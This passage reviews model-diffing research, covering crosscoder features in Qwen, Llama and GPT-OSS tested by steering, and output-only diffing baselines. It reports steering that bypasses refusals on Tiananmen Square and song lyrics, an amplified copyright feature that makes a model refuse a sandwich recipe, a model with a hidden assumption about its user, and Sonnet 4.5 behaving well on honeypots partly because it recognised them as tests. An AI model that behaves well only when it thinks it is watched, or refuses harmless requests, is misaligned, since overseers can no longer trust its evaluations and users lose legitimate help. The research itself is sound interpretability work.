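The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model. Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the ones that did, a language model first flagged descriptions that sounded potentially harmful, and the researchers then tested candidates by steering. Three of the results are especially relevant to goals:

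| Feature | Model | When suppressed | When amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B | Answers a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses | Writes pro-government propaganda |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No notable effect | Asserts American superiority |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Attempts song lyrics that it normally refuses to provide | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright |

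All three features had the highest exclusivity score. Anthropic reports that the Communist Party feature also appeared in all five crosscoders that the researchers trained on Llama and Qwen, and the American exceptionalism feature in four of them. A similar Communist Party feature appeared in the DeepSeek model, but this is weaker confirmation than a match in an unrelated model would be, because DeepSeek built this model on a Qwen3-8B base.

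Any of these features could reflect a goal, a trained policy for responding to certain requests, or knowledge that the other model lacks. For Qwen's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, a policy is the best explanation. Qwen gave a more truthful answer once the feature was suppressed, so missing knowledge did not cause the refusal. It is less clear what Llama lacks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* claims only that Llama has no matching direction, and allows that Llama may still have knowledge of what alignment with the Party is. Asking Llama to write a speech for a Party official would test whether it does.

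A test for a goal would give Qwen a task in which nobody asks about politics, such as shortening a newspaper archive by deleting half of the articles. If Qwen preferentially deleted articles critical of the Chinese Communist Party, and stopped doing so when the researchers suppressed the feature, that would be much better evidence of a goal than a refusal is. When the researchers amplified the feature on prompts about other countries, Qwen still brought up the Party. This suggests that the feature represents the topic as well as any attitude towards it.

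The American exceptionalism feature is the weakest candidate for a goal. Llama's ordinary answer was balanced, and suppressing the feature made no noticeable difference, so there is no sign that it influenced the model's normal behaviour on those prompts. The feature may just represent a kind of rhetoric that Llama can produce on demand.

GPT-OSS-20B's copyright feature most likely belongs to a policy too. Suppressing the feature led the model to try reciting lyrics, but it soon began inventing them, so the feature isn't what allows the model to recite lyrics. The sandwich recipe raises the same question as Gemma's refusal features, since amplifying the copyright feature may make the model classify uncopyrighted text as copyrighted. Asking both models to label texts as copyrighted or not would help settle this.

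None of these comparisons matched the models on skill. Models this different would be hard to match on skill in general, but a researcher can still match them on the few skills that matter for a particular feature.

### When internals add something to outputs

Anyone could discover GPT-OSS-20B's copyright policy by asking it for lyrics, although the researchers hadn't known to look for it. This raises the question of whether comparing internals finds anything that a good comparison of outputs would miss. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. Each pair of models answered 1,000 real user prompts. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, which are then grouped into general descriptions. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes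 the answers, and an SAE on the reader picks out features that are active more often on one model's answers. This method uses the reader's internals but not those of the models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues tested each description on 500 new prompts, using two measures. Frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge saw the described difference. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the description pointed to the right model. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, for example, the description about harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) but pointed to the right model on all 17 (an accuracy of 100%).

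The two methods did about equally well on both measures and differed mainly in how abstract their descriptions were. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's description was that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. Both descriptions were correct, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the language model's descriptions included the fact that the risky-advice model gave far shorter answers than the model it was derived from, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Someone choosing a contrast pair can use either method to find such confounds with little effort before comparing activations.

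Both methods failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is female. Like Google DeepMind's diffing agent, they reported that the model's answers were shorter and worse, and missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never came up in the answers, so no method that reads only these answers could have found it. Few of the prompts gave it a chance to appear, and even on prompts that do, the model shows it rarely and inconsistently. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have helped, but they didn't test this. Better prompts might also have helped.

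An SAE therefore adds little when it is applied only to answers that a language model can also read. Access to the compared models' own internals can reveal information that a model has but doesn't mention, as with the features that grew on Sonnet 4.5's honeypot prompts. It also lets researchers intervene. Sonnet 4.5's outputs showed that it never misbehaved on the honeypots and often remarked that they were tests, but researchers had to steer the model to show that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising them.
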